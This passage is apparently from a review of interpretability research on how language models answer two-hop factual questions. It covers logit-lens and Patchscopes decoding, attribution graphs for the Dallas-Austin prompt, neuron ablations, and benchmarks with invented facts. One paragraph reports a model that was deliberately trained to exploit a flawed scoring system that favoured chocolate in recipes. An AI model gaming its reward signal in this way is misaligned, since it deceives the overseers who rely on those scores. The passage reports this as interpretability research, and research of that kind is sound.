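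The compositionality gap remained large in this format. It fell with size in the Llama 3 models and in OLMo 2, where it went from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These figures are averages over four tasks. On individual tasks, Llama 3 (3B) failed on between 20% and 100% of the combined questions for which it could do each step. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the model has to infer both steps from examples. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

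They then studied how Llama 3 (3B) got its right answers. In one task, the input "Cape Fear" leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer, at each position from the input onwards, and noted the rank of the intermediate's first token among all tokens in the vocabulary. The score for an example is the highest reciprocal rank at any of these places:

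score = 1 ÷ (best rank of the intermediate).

A score of 1 means the intermediate ranked first somewhere, 0.5 means its best rank was second, and a score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten. For tasks the model could also do in the reverse order, such as translating a word and then finding its opposite, the score uses whichever intermediate was easier to read.

Khandelwal and Pavlick analysed only examples in which the model answered each step and the combined question correctly, and dropped tasks with fewer than ten such examples, which left 12 tasks. Translated opposites ("bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico") and the birth years of film directors were the two extremes described earlier. Of the examples, 82% had either a strong trace of the intermediate (a score of at least 0.5) or almost none (below 0.1). The share was between 77% and 85% in four other models, including Llama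 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (13B).

Scores for the intermediate's visibility explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22), and intermediates were often visible in examples that the model got wrong. If the low scores do reflect a direct route, that route can be about as reliable as one through the intermediate.

### One offset in place of two lookups

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the choice of route depends on how the model arranges words in its vector space. In older word-embedding models, the same offset often links many pairs of words, so that adding one fixed vector to a country's vector leads approximately to its capital. If the first step of a question adds an offset t₁ and the second adds t₂, then

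x + t₁ + t₂ = x + t, where t = t₁ + t₂.

A model could learn t as a single offset and add it to every input of that type, without needing to compute x + t₁, the vector that would represent the bridge. This would suit a transformer, whose layers already add their outputs to the residual stream.

To test the idea, the researchers fitted one offset per task so that

u ≈ e + t,

where e is the average starting vector of the input's tokens and u is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They fitted t on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between e + t and u on the rest. The better the offset fitted a task, the less visible its intermediates were (r² = 0.65). The average across all five models was 0.66. More general linear maps, which can also rotate and stretch the input, predicted the visibility of the intermediates less well, with an average r² of 0.53. These maps start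 from the input's embedding, unlike the linear rules of Hernandez and colleagues, which start from an enriched subject vector.

An offset can't fully explain how a model answers factual questions. Because t is the same for every input, it preserves the differences between them. Two films whose directors were born in the same year would therefore need nearly the same starting vector, but the words "Cape Fear" don't indicate 1942. An offset could move every film's vector towards the region that contains years, but something else must select the right year. That could be a fact about the film in its enriched vector, in which case the direct mapping depends on many memorised associations.

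A task may also score well on the cosine measure merely because its answers have similar vectors. If the vectors for all years point in similar directions, a single offset will score well without distinguishing 1942 from 1971. The results for the separate steps are consistent with this. An offset's fit to the second step, which has the same answers as the full task, predicted the visibility of intermediates with an r² of 0.51, compared with only 0.02 for the first step. The correlation is also based on 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the target language, and nobody changed the geometry to see whether the route would change.

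Random facts have no such regularity for a model to exploit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used facts from an invented world, and found that a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer reproduced the model's computation almost perfectly for single facts. The map worked clearly less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to perform a lookup.

### Looking for a hidden bridge

The logit lens may have missed some intermediates, especially since Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each. This probably makes directors harder to detect than opposites, because "authentic" is a common word that the model could output as is, while a vector for Scorsese need not favour the token "Martin". The possibility of missed intermediates is worth taking seriously because the bridge vectors that worked best in Shi's fine-tuning experiments were not the ones trained to predict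 the entity's name.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with the repetition version of Patchscopes. The general patterns were similar, but the correlation with the offset fell from an r² of 0.65 to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to these intermediates. The correlation may also depend partly on the tool. They note that this version of Patchscopes was designed to decode the model's next token, not an intermediate. Biran and colleagues used the description version, which recovered bridge entities from early layers where those entities were not among the top tokens in the logit lens. A similar search on the film questions would be a stronger test.

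Khandelwal and Pavlick also used activation patching to test whether the intermediates affected the answer. They took a vector from one task and inserted it into another with the same first step but a different second step. For example, they could ask the model for the German word for the opposite of "philosophical", save the vector in which "practical" was easiest to read, and insert it when asking for the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus". If the vector represents "practical" and the model uses it, the output should move towards the Spanish word for "practical".

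In the translation tasks, the patch had an average effect of +0.20 on the predicted new answer and −0.95 on the original one. The German word for "practical" also gained 0.24, so the vector carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German, as well as the English opposite. The patch lowered the original answer much more than it raised the new one, but the gain for the Spanish word is evidence that the model used the intermediate. The effects were smaller for questions about a product's manufacturer. Between two arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the finished answer.

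The effects were weaker in examples whose intermediates had scored 0.2 or less, which supports the idea that the model answered them in a different way. However, the researchers inserted every vector at layer 18 and at about the same relative position, because intermediates were most visible there in the high-scoring examples. If the model used a bridge in earlier layers for the low-scoring examples, the patch would have come too late to affect it. Biran and colleagues first found bridge entities at around layer 9 in the larger Llama 3 8B. The patching experiment is therefore good evidence for composition in the translation tasks, but weaker evidence that the model skips the director in the film task.

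### Switching routes or using both

The reciprocal rank itself produces some of the split between high and low scores, so the split doesn't by itself show that the model chooses one route for each prompt. Ranks 1 and 2 count as high, every rank from 11 to the bottom of the vocabulary scores below 0.1, and only ranks 3 to 10 fall in between. If the ranks of intermediates varied smoothly over thousands of places, most would still score low, and any that reached the top two would form a separate group.

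The split also comes largely from differences between tasks. Nearly all translation examples scored high and nearly all film examples scored low, so pooling them produces two peaks even if the model handles every example within a task the same way. Scores were spread much more evenly for the task of adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. If the model does switch between routes, the route seems to depend more often on the type of question than on the individual prompt.

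Even a real split in the scores would describe only the route through the intermediate, because the score measures how visible the intermediate is and not how much a direct route contributes. On a translation prompt with a score of 1, the model might still get part of the answer's logit directly from the input word. The same data would result if the direct route were active on every prompt and the route through the intermediate only on some. To distinguish this from switching between routes, researchers would have to suppress the bridge entity on individual prompts and measure how much support for the answer remains.

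## The view that both routes contribute to the same answer

On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use the bridge entity and a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the Anthropic model works out that Dallas is in Texas and combines this with the request for a capital. A direct connection from Dallas also raises the score of "Austin". Decoding can't reveal such a connection, so the researchers used an approximate copy of the model, with parts that are easier to interpret, to trace how information flows through it.

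### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Single neurons make poor units for such a trace because they typically respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the MLP layers called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are features, artificial neurons that stay inactive on most text and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ lists the activations of the features in layer k, and Dₖᵢ is the matrix that converts them into output at layer i, the substitute for the MLP output mᵢ is

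D₁ᵢa₁ + D₂ᵢa₂ + … + Dᵢᵢaᵢ.

Training brings this sum close to mᵢ and penalises using many features at once. The Haiku version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

A replacement model is an approximate copy of the original with this substitute in place of its MLP layers. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the copy departs from the original, and they fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the original's values. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, though it may compute the same output differently.

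With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The attribution graph for the prompt has an edge for each such effect, with the strength

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, just as the logit of a word is a sum of contributions. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings and label each group.

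### The graph for the Dallas prompt

In Haiku's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, and both also have direct edges to the output "Austin".

The route through the bridge entity therefore ends in something much like the additive scheme that Chughtai and colleagues described for single facts. One group of features supplies the state, the other supplies the type of answer, and both support "Austin". But the "say Austin" features can do more than add these contributions, because a feature becomes active only when its input passes a threshold. They can therefore respond to Texas and capital together when neither would be enough alone.

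The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues compare the whole arrangement to what biologists call a coherent feedforward loop, in which a source acts on a target both directly and through an intermediate, and both effects have the same sign.

The shortcut is direct only in the sense that no other feature comes in between. Attention heads still have to carry the information from "Dallas" to the last position. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues interpret direct edges to the output as produced by attention heads alone. If the same holds here, the shortcut may be a set of heads whose own weights link Dallas to Austin. This would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that some heads in older models could link a subject to an answer without any enrichment.

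The graph also contains a feature that becomes active just before the right answer, "Austin", is likely to appear and lowers that word's score. Lindsey and colleagues saw such features in the late layers of many graphs and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are uncertain.

### Inhibiting and swapping features

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main connections in Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal value, then measured the effect on the other groups and the output. They had finalized the groups and labels before running these tests.

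Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group led the model to give completions that were not capitals. So Haiku computes the state and the type of answer largely independently and then combines them.

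The next experiment changed the bridge entity from Texas to California. The researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with features for California and for saying "Sacramento". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features, and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

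Swaps with other places also worked. In some swaps, all with places that are not US states, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

The swap is the best evidence that Haiku uses the bridge entity. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin should have kept its answer. Instead, the later part of the computation used the new state and produced its capital.

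The evidence for the shortcut is weaker because it comes only from the graph. None of these experiments removed the direct edges from Dallas to Austin while leaving the Texas features alone. Inhibiting Dallas affects both routes, since both start there. The result "Sacramento" shows that the direct edges couldn't preserve the original answer against a strong signal for California, but they may still have contributed something.

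### The missing shares

Lindsey and colleagues show that both routes exist in the graph, but they don't report what share of the support for "Austin" comes from each. Their interventions are not suited to measuring it. Suppose that the Texas route adds 3 points to the logit of "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and another capital has a logit of 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Texas features set to | From Texas | From the shortcut | "Austin" | Other capital | Answer |
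|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Austin |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Austin |
| Minus their normal value | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Other capital |

In this example, the shortcut is strong enough to produce the right answer alone, but setting the Texas features to negative values would make the answer appear to depend on Texas. Setting them to zero would be a better test of the shortcut, although it would miss any part of the Texas signal that the features don't capture.

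Another case from the same paper shows that inhibiting a route can change a model's answer even when other routes contributed more to it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system that favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said chocolate. Features representing the scoring system's biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and several routes that didn't depend on them contributed more. Yet inhibiting these features changed the answer to vegetables.

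For single facts, the evidence for parallel routes is more complete. Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. One route ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other ran from Jordan's name to features for basketball, which also lowered the score of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route strongly affected the logit of "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the features at the start of the other. This shows that each route matters and that neither simply feeds the other, which has not been shown for the Dallas shortcut. It also supports the account from Chughtai and colleagues with a different method. Lindsey and colleagues describe such parallel mechanisms as the norm in the prompts they studied.

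### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that two routes can coexist, but not how often they do. A prompt with one clear chain of familiar places may also be easier to trace than most.

The second limit is that the graphs show what information the attention heads moved between positions, but not why the heads drew on those positions. The interventions also kept the attention weights at their values from the original run. If the word "state" helped the model mainly by directing attention to "Dallas", the graph would show little of the word's effect. This gap matters for factual recall because in several newer models the requested relation changes which heads read the subject. The OpenMOSS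 research group has since extended the method with interpretable units for attention. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring such graphs, offers this version for Qwen3-1.7B and has used it to redraw the Dallas graph.

The error terms are a third problem. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the graph represents what it misses as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace where their contributions come from. If an error node supports "Austin", that support could come from the bridge route, the shortcut or neither, and calculating the edges exactly wouldn't settle which.

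Cross-layer features may also make a route look more direct than it is. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed these repeated steps, so the interaction was no longer visible. Something similar could explain a direct edge from Dallas to Austin. A Dallas feature can write to the outputs of much later MLP layers, and in the original model those layers may have computed the same output from Texas. In that case, part of the apparent shortcut would go through the bridge entity.

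Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a route that spans many layers is harder to confirm than a single edge.

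### The same circuit in a model's own neurons

In 2026, Arora and colleagues avoided reconstruction errors by tracing neurons directly. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, answers 50 questions about state capitals. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. To make the estimate reliable, they treated the attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model as constants when calculating the slope. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's top five answers.

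On the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

These clusters match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, even though the model and the units were both different. However, the researchers already had the Haiku circuit as a guide and left out 234 neurons, which makes the match weaker evidence.

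They then multiplied the activations in each cluster by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". Suppressing the Texas cluster led the model to name capitals of other states, as inhibiting the Dallas features had done in Haiku. The "state" cluster may matter less because Dallas and "capital" are enough to suggest Austin. They could be enough because the model has a shortcut, or because it recalls Texas whenever it processes "Dallas".

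One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, in layer 23, had a surprisingly large effect. Its automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state was evidently available as a possible answer, and this neuron helped the model give the capital instead. Small models that fail on two-hop questions often give the bridge entity as their answer too.

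This result doesn't rule out a shortcut. A neuron that promotes capitals in general would support "Austin" however the model arrived at it, so weakening the neuron could make the model answer "Texas" even if Dallas also supported "Austin" directly. The result also doesn't show that only this neuron could fill this role.

### Automated tests on more prompts

Grouping features by hand is slow and can be selective. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) retained 1,182 features in its graph of the Dallas prompt, whereas the public, hand-curated graph for the same prompt had 22, in five groups.

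Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They described each neuron by the input words that affected it and the output words that it affected, and an algorithm sorted neurons with similar profiles into 64 clusters. They then set one cluster at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, most clusters made little difference, but three had notable effects:

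| Cluster set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| First word of a capital city | "Texas" 93.4% |
| Neurons that suppress southern capitals | "Austin" 98.4% |

The second row is the closest test of what remains without the bridge entity. "Austin" lost almost half its probability but stayed the most likely answer by a wide margin. "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", suggests that the model still favored capitals in the region. Some of the remaining support for "Austin" may come from the shortcut, but neurons outside the cluster may also represent Texas. Because the cluster combines Dallas with Texas, setting it to zero may weaken both routes. The experiment shows that "Austin" had support from elsewhere in the network, but it doesn't identify the source.

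"Austin" lost its first place when Arora and colleagues suppressed two hand-picked Texas neurons, but kept it when they zeroed an entire cluster for Dallas and Texas. The two tests may have involved different neurons. The strength of the intervention may also matter, since the first test allowed negative multiples of the normal activation, while the second only reduced activations to zero.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the bridge entity in a larger set of prompts. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small 2024 model, 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. GPT-5 mini then described the features in each pruned graph and grouped them. It found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand. Two contained bridge features that GPT-5 mini had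 failed to group, and one had none.

GPT-5 mini was given each question and Gemma's most likely answers when it formed the groups, so it may have been biased toward finding the expected state or country. This is less of a concern because setting the bridge group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both effects also appeared on questions Gemma had originally answered wrongly. In some of these failures, Gemma had probably identified the bridge entity, but the signal was too weak to determine the answer.

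These results extend the evidence for the bridge route well beyond the Dallas example. They are weaker evidence that the two routes coexist, because Patel and colleagues tested for bridge features but not for direct edges from the first entity to the answer. The near-perfect rate also may not hold for questions about film directors or chief executives, because all 100 questions ask for capitals, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the visibility of the bridge entity varies greatly by question type.

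### Broad recall followed by extraction

*Layer-Order Inversion*, published in January 2026, explains differently how the routes coexist. It proposes that the model recalls many possibly relevant facts at once, including facts for later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer. Under this account, which the paper calls probabilistic recall-and-extract, a model does not have to finish one hop before it starts the next.

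In this account, vertical recall happens across layers and is close to the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Horizontal recall happens across tokens, as each new word narrows down what the question could be about. By the last word, the combination of words may already make certain answers likely, even if no layer has yet worked through the chain. The paper compares this early signal to intuition. On the Dallas prompt, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" could favour "Austin" at the last position before the model has used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas.

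The main evidence concerns when each entity becomes readable. The researchers used GPT-J, from 2021, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024, on questions with two to four hops from *MQuAKE*. They kept questions for which the model answered both the full question and every single hop correctly. With the description version of Patchscopes, they looked for the first bridge entity at the end of the subject's name and for the final answer at the last position. The average first layers were:

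| Hops | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared more than one layer before the first of the three bridge entities. A strictly sequential circuit can't produce this order. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first by four to six layers. In the averages for GPT-J, the answer didn't appear before the first bridge entity at any number of hops.

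The averages hide differences between questions. Among the questions for which both entities were readable in Llama 3, the answer became readable strictly first in 37.2% of those with two hops, 46.0% of those with three and 69.8% of those with four. So even with two hops, more than a third of these questions had an order that the sequential account doesn't predict. Either the model often has access to the answer before it has worked out the bridge entity, or the measurement often gets the order wrong.

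Measurement error is a serious possibility at such early layers. A vector from layer 4 may contain little information, and Patchscopes can then produce nearly random text. The researchers point out that this text may mention a common country or city that happens to be the right answer. They repeated the procedure three times for every question, and the score depends on the earliest layer at which the entity appears, so a single lucky match can make an answer seem to emerge too soon. To address this, they also filtered out the least relevant texts. Under the stricter of their two main filters for this comparison, the answer still came first on four-hop questions in Llama 3, but only by a sixth of a layer (5.76 versus 5.93).

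Even a real early signal for the answer may be a guess based on part of the question, a shortcut that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude from their dataset. Patchscopes would count a correct guess of this kind as early recall.

### Whether the early answer matters

To test whether early recall affects the output, the researchers reversed the causal tracing method that Meng and colleagues had used. Instead of restoring a clean value in a noisy run, they put one value from the noisy run into the normal run. The effect is

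effect = probability of the answer in the normal run − probability after the replacement.

This leaves the rest of the normal computation in place, whereas the original method starts from a run in which noise has already disrupted every route.

In GPT-J, replacing early-layer values at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much smaller at the last tokens than at the subject. The paper concludes that weaker models rely more on the intuition-like signal. In both models, disturbing attention at the last position in deep layers also had a clear effect. This effect grew with the number of hops and is consistent with the extraction step.

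But the two kinds of evidence don't fit together well. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appears unusually early, yet changing the model's early vectors at the last tokens has little effect. GPT-J depends more on those vectors, although its answers appear later, on average, than the first bridge entity. If early recall of the answer were an important route, we would expect the model with the early answer to also depend strongly on these vectors. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be readable without contributing much to the output.

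### Adding probabilities and adding logits

*Layer-Order Inversion* expresses the coexistence of routes as a sum over possible paths. For the Dallas prompt, its equation becomes

On this view, the probability that a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas is approximately the sum of the contributions from each path. The hop-by-hop path contributes the probability that the model uses it, multiplied by the probability of getting Texas from Dallas and the probability of getting Austin from Texas. The direct path contributes the probability that the model uses it, multiplied by the probability that it produces Austin. Other paths may add to the total.

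The first term describes the sequential account and the second describes direct recall. Their balance should depend on the model's reliability and the number of hops. Suppose these are the only two paths, with weights of 0.7 for hop-by-hop reasoning and 0.3 for direct recall, and that direct recall gives the right answer with probability 0.6. If the model succeeds at each hop with probability 0.9, direct recall contributes 24% of the probability of a right answer on two-hop questions and 28% on four-hop questions. If each hop succeeds with probability 0.6, the shares are 42% and 66%. This invented example shows why direct recall could matter more in weaker models and on longer questions, as the paper suggests.

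The paper doesn't estimate any of these weights for a real model, which leaves the account flexible enough to cover most known results. In this account, hop-aligned circuits are the most probable path, and shortcuts are cases in which direct recall decides the answer. The account attributes the success of back-patching to vectors from deep layers strengthening recall in shallow ones. Without measured weights, it is hard to say which result would count against the account.

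The equation also differs from a transformer in that it adds the probabilities of alternative paths, as if the model followed one of them on each occasion. In the graph from Lindsey and colleagues, both routes are active on the same prompt, and their contributions add up before the softmax. If each route gave "Austin" a logit lead of 2 over its only rival, its probability would be 98% with both routes and 88% with either one alone. Removing a route would lower the probability by only 10 percentage points, even though that route had supplied half of the lead. In the sum over paths, removing a path lowers the probability by the path's full contribution, unless the remaining weights change. To compare the two descriptions, researchers would have to remove each route separately on the same prompts and measure both logits and probabilities.

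## How well models answer two-hop questions when shortcuts are excluded

To measure how often the route through the bridge entity works by itself, researchers ask questions that should have no shortcut. Some filter questions about real facts, while others teach a model invented facts or write questions too unusual to have appeared in any training text. Results range from complete failure to perfect scores.

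### Filtering questions about real facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset in 2024 for this purpose. They removed every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in a model's training text, such as the one about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. They also chose relations carefully and removed cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from a partial match.

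Their measure, latent composability, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, among those for which it knows both facts. It is roughly the reverse of the compositionality gap. The best models of the time reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out their reasoning, so they could usually combine the facts once the bridge entity was in the text.

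The 80% score on country questions is good evidence that latent composition works on some ordinary questions. But because the score on year questions is only 5%, we can learn little about a model from an overall average. A model with these two scores would get 61% on a dataset with three country questions for every year question, and 24% if the proportions were reversed.

The filter may have missed some memorised pairs, because companies rarely publish their training text and, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* notes, text on that scale is hard to search. Removing pairs that occur together also probably removes the best-known entities, which may be the easiest to reason about. The filter does not exclude direct mappings that cover a whole class of inputs.

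More recent models still often get these questions wrong. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using 30 relations that have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They tested each model only on chains in which it could recall every fact. With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, at most 12% of four-hop questions and 2% to 6% of six-hop questions.

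Their filter was looser than the one for SOCRATES. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later one. One of their example questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata may have no direct link between the film and the year, but many web pages mention both. Some of the two-hop successes could therefore come from memorised pairs.

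The drop on longer chains fits that suspicion. If a model joined each fact to the next with an independent 64% chance of success, it would answer 0.64³, or 26%, of four-hop questions. The best model answered less than half that share. Shortcuts may have raised the two-hop scores and been rarer on long chains, or each further lookup may be harder than the last because fewer layers remain.

### Two invented facts

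Researchers who use invented facts don't have to search the training text. *Lessons*, first posted in 2024 and later revised, uses 693 made-up chains about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. These examples gave the models a chance to learn to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Every question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the facts rather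 than particular sentences.

The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on the 243 test chains was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss, which would fall if a model gave the right city even slightly more probability. The loss was nearly the same as when the answers were shuffled at random among the questions, so there was no sign that these models favored the right city.

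This design rules out memorised pairs, since no text had linked Russ to Showing. It is much less clear whether the failure carries over to facts learned in pretraining. Each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop question, and the paper acknowledges that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn a general method. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on several two-hop questions per fact, and it still needed a very long training run.

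The researchers also tried to force the first hop by adding a second training goal while fine-tuning Llama. The goal applied to the vector at layer 10, at the end of the bridge entity's description. In one version the vector had to predict the entity's name through the logit lens, and in another it had to resemble the name's starting vector. Neither version improved two-hop accuracy. However, the training didn't carry over to the test questions, where the vectors barely indicated the right entity, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the second hop would have worked with a good bridge vector.

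### One invented fact and one real one

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to recall the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from pretraining. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering 63 question types.

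The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. It was very unlikely to answer a question whose second fact it didn't know, so it answered about 31% (20 ÷ 65) of the questions for which it knew both facts. This score is modest, but the pretraining text could not have associated Nadia with Odersky.

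Guessing is a smaller worry, because the loss was also well below the loss for random answers. Some names may have made the answer easier to guess, though. In one of the paper's examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But nothing in her name could point to Scala.

Part of the composition may have happened during fine-tuning. Learning that Nadia likes Scala may have made the model's vector for her resemble Scala's, including the features that point to Odersky. The model could then retrieve the creator from her vector without first retrieving the language. It would still have combined two facts that it learned separately, but with one lookup at the time of the question instead of two.

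An early version of the paper named the failure with invented facts the "Two-Hop Curse". The revised version calls models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" and warns against drawing general conclusions from either experiment. That seems right. The clear success in the mixed experiment is enough to show that the ability exists. The failure with two invented facts shows that a model can recall both facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them.

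### Entities as answers and as inputs

*Lessons* offers a hypothesis about the failure. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training rewards it for building a vector that gives the token "Hay" a high logit at the top of the network. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from the vector for the token "Hay" at the bottom. Nothing requires these two vectors to be alike, but in the two-hop question the first lookup produces the output vector and the second needs the input vector.

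Written reasoning removes the mismatch because the model outputs the token "Hay", which then enters the network at the first layer like any other word in the prompt. The researchers also found that two-hop accuracy rose above zero when they put both facts in the same training document. They suggest that the model may have learned to go directly from Russ to Showing, so the result is poor evidence for latent composition.

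Later experiments support the hypothesis. Two-hop accuracy was much higher, both in Shi's fine-tuned models and in the looped transformers of Zhang and colleagues, when the vector for the bridge entity resembled the vector produced when that entity was given as an input.

The hypothesis might also explain why a real second fact helps, which *Lessons* does not explain. Scala appears in ordinary text both as the answer to some questions and as the subject of others, so pretraining has many opportunities to align its two vectors. Hay was the answer in only one fact and the subject in only one other. The same reasoning could apply to SOCRATES, since countries are the subject of many facts, while a year is usually just the answer. But years differ from countries in other ways too, including that there are many of them for a model to confuse.

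### Facts in the prompt

If a model fails because it can't retrieve the second fact from its weights, it should do better when the prompt contains both facts. It does. Detkov and colleagues gave their models the facts of each chain under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. The models couldn't rely on memory, and they had to follow the right chain from its beginning. Their scores on two-hop questions were perfect:

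| Where the facts were | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's weights only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| In the prompt, with invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| In the prompt, with real names | | 36–71% |

In the last row, the models did far better on six-hop questions with real names than the other two scores added together would suggest. Having two sources for every fact may have made each lookup more reliable. But real names also bring back the shortcuts that the invented names removed. If a chain starts with a French film, for instance, a French city is a better guess than a Japanese one, and a model can discard many of the decoys without following any links.

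Perfect scores at two hops don't mean that models can follow any two links in a prompt. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random network of 50 to 60 points with meaningless two-letter labels. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. Memory and association can't help with this task, and guessing helps only a little. But it is harder than following a chain, because each point has several neighbours and the model must avoid naming one that is only one step away.

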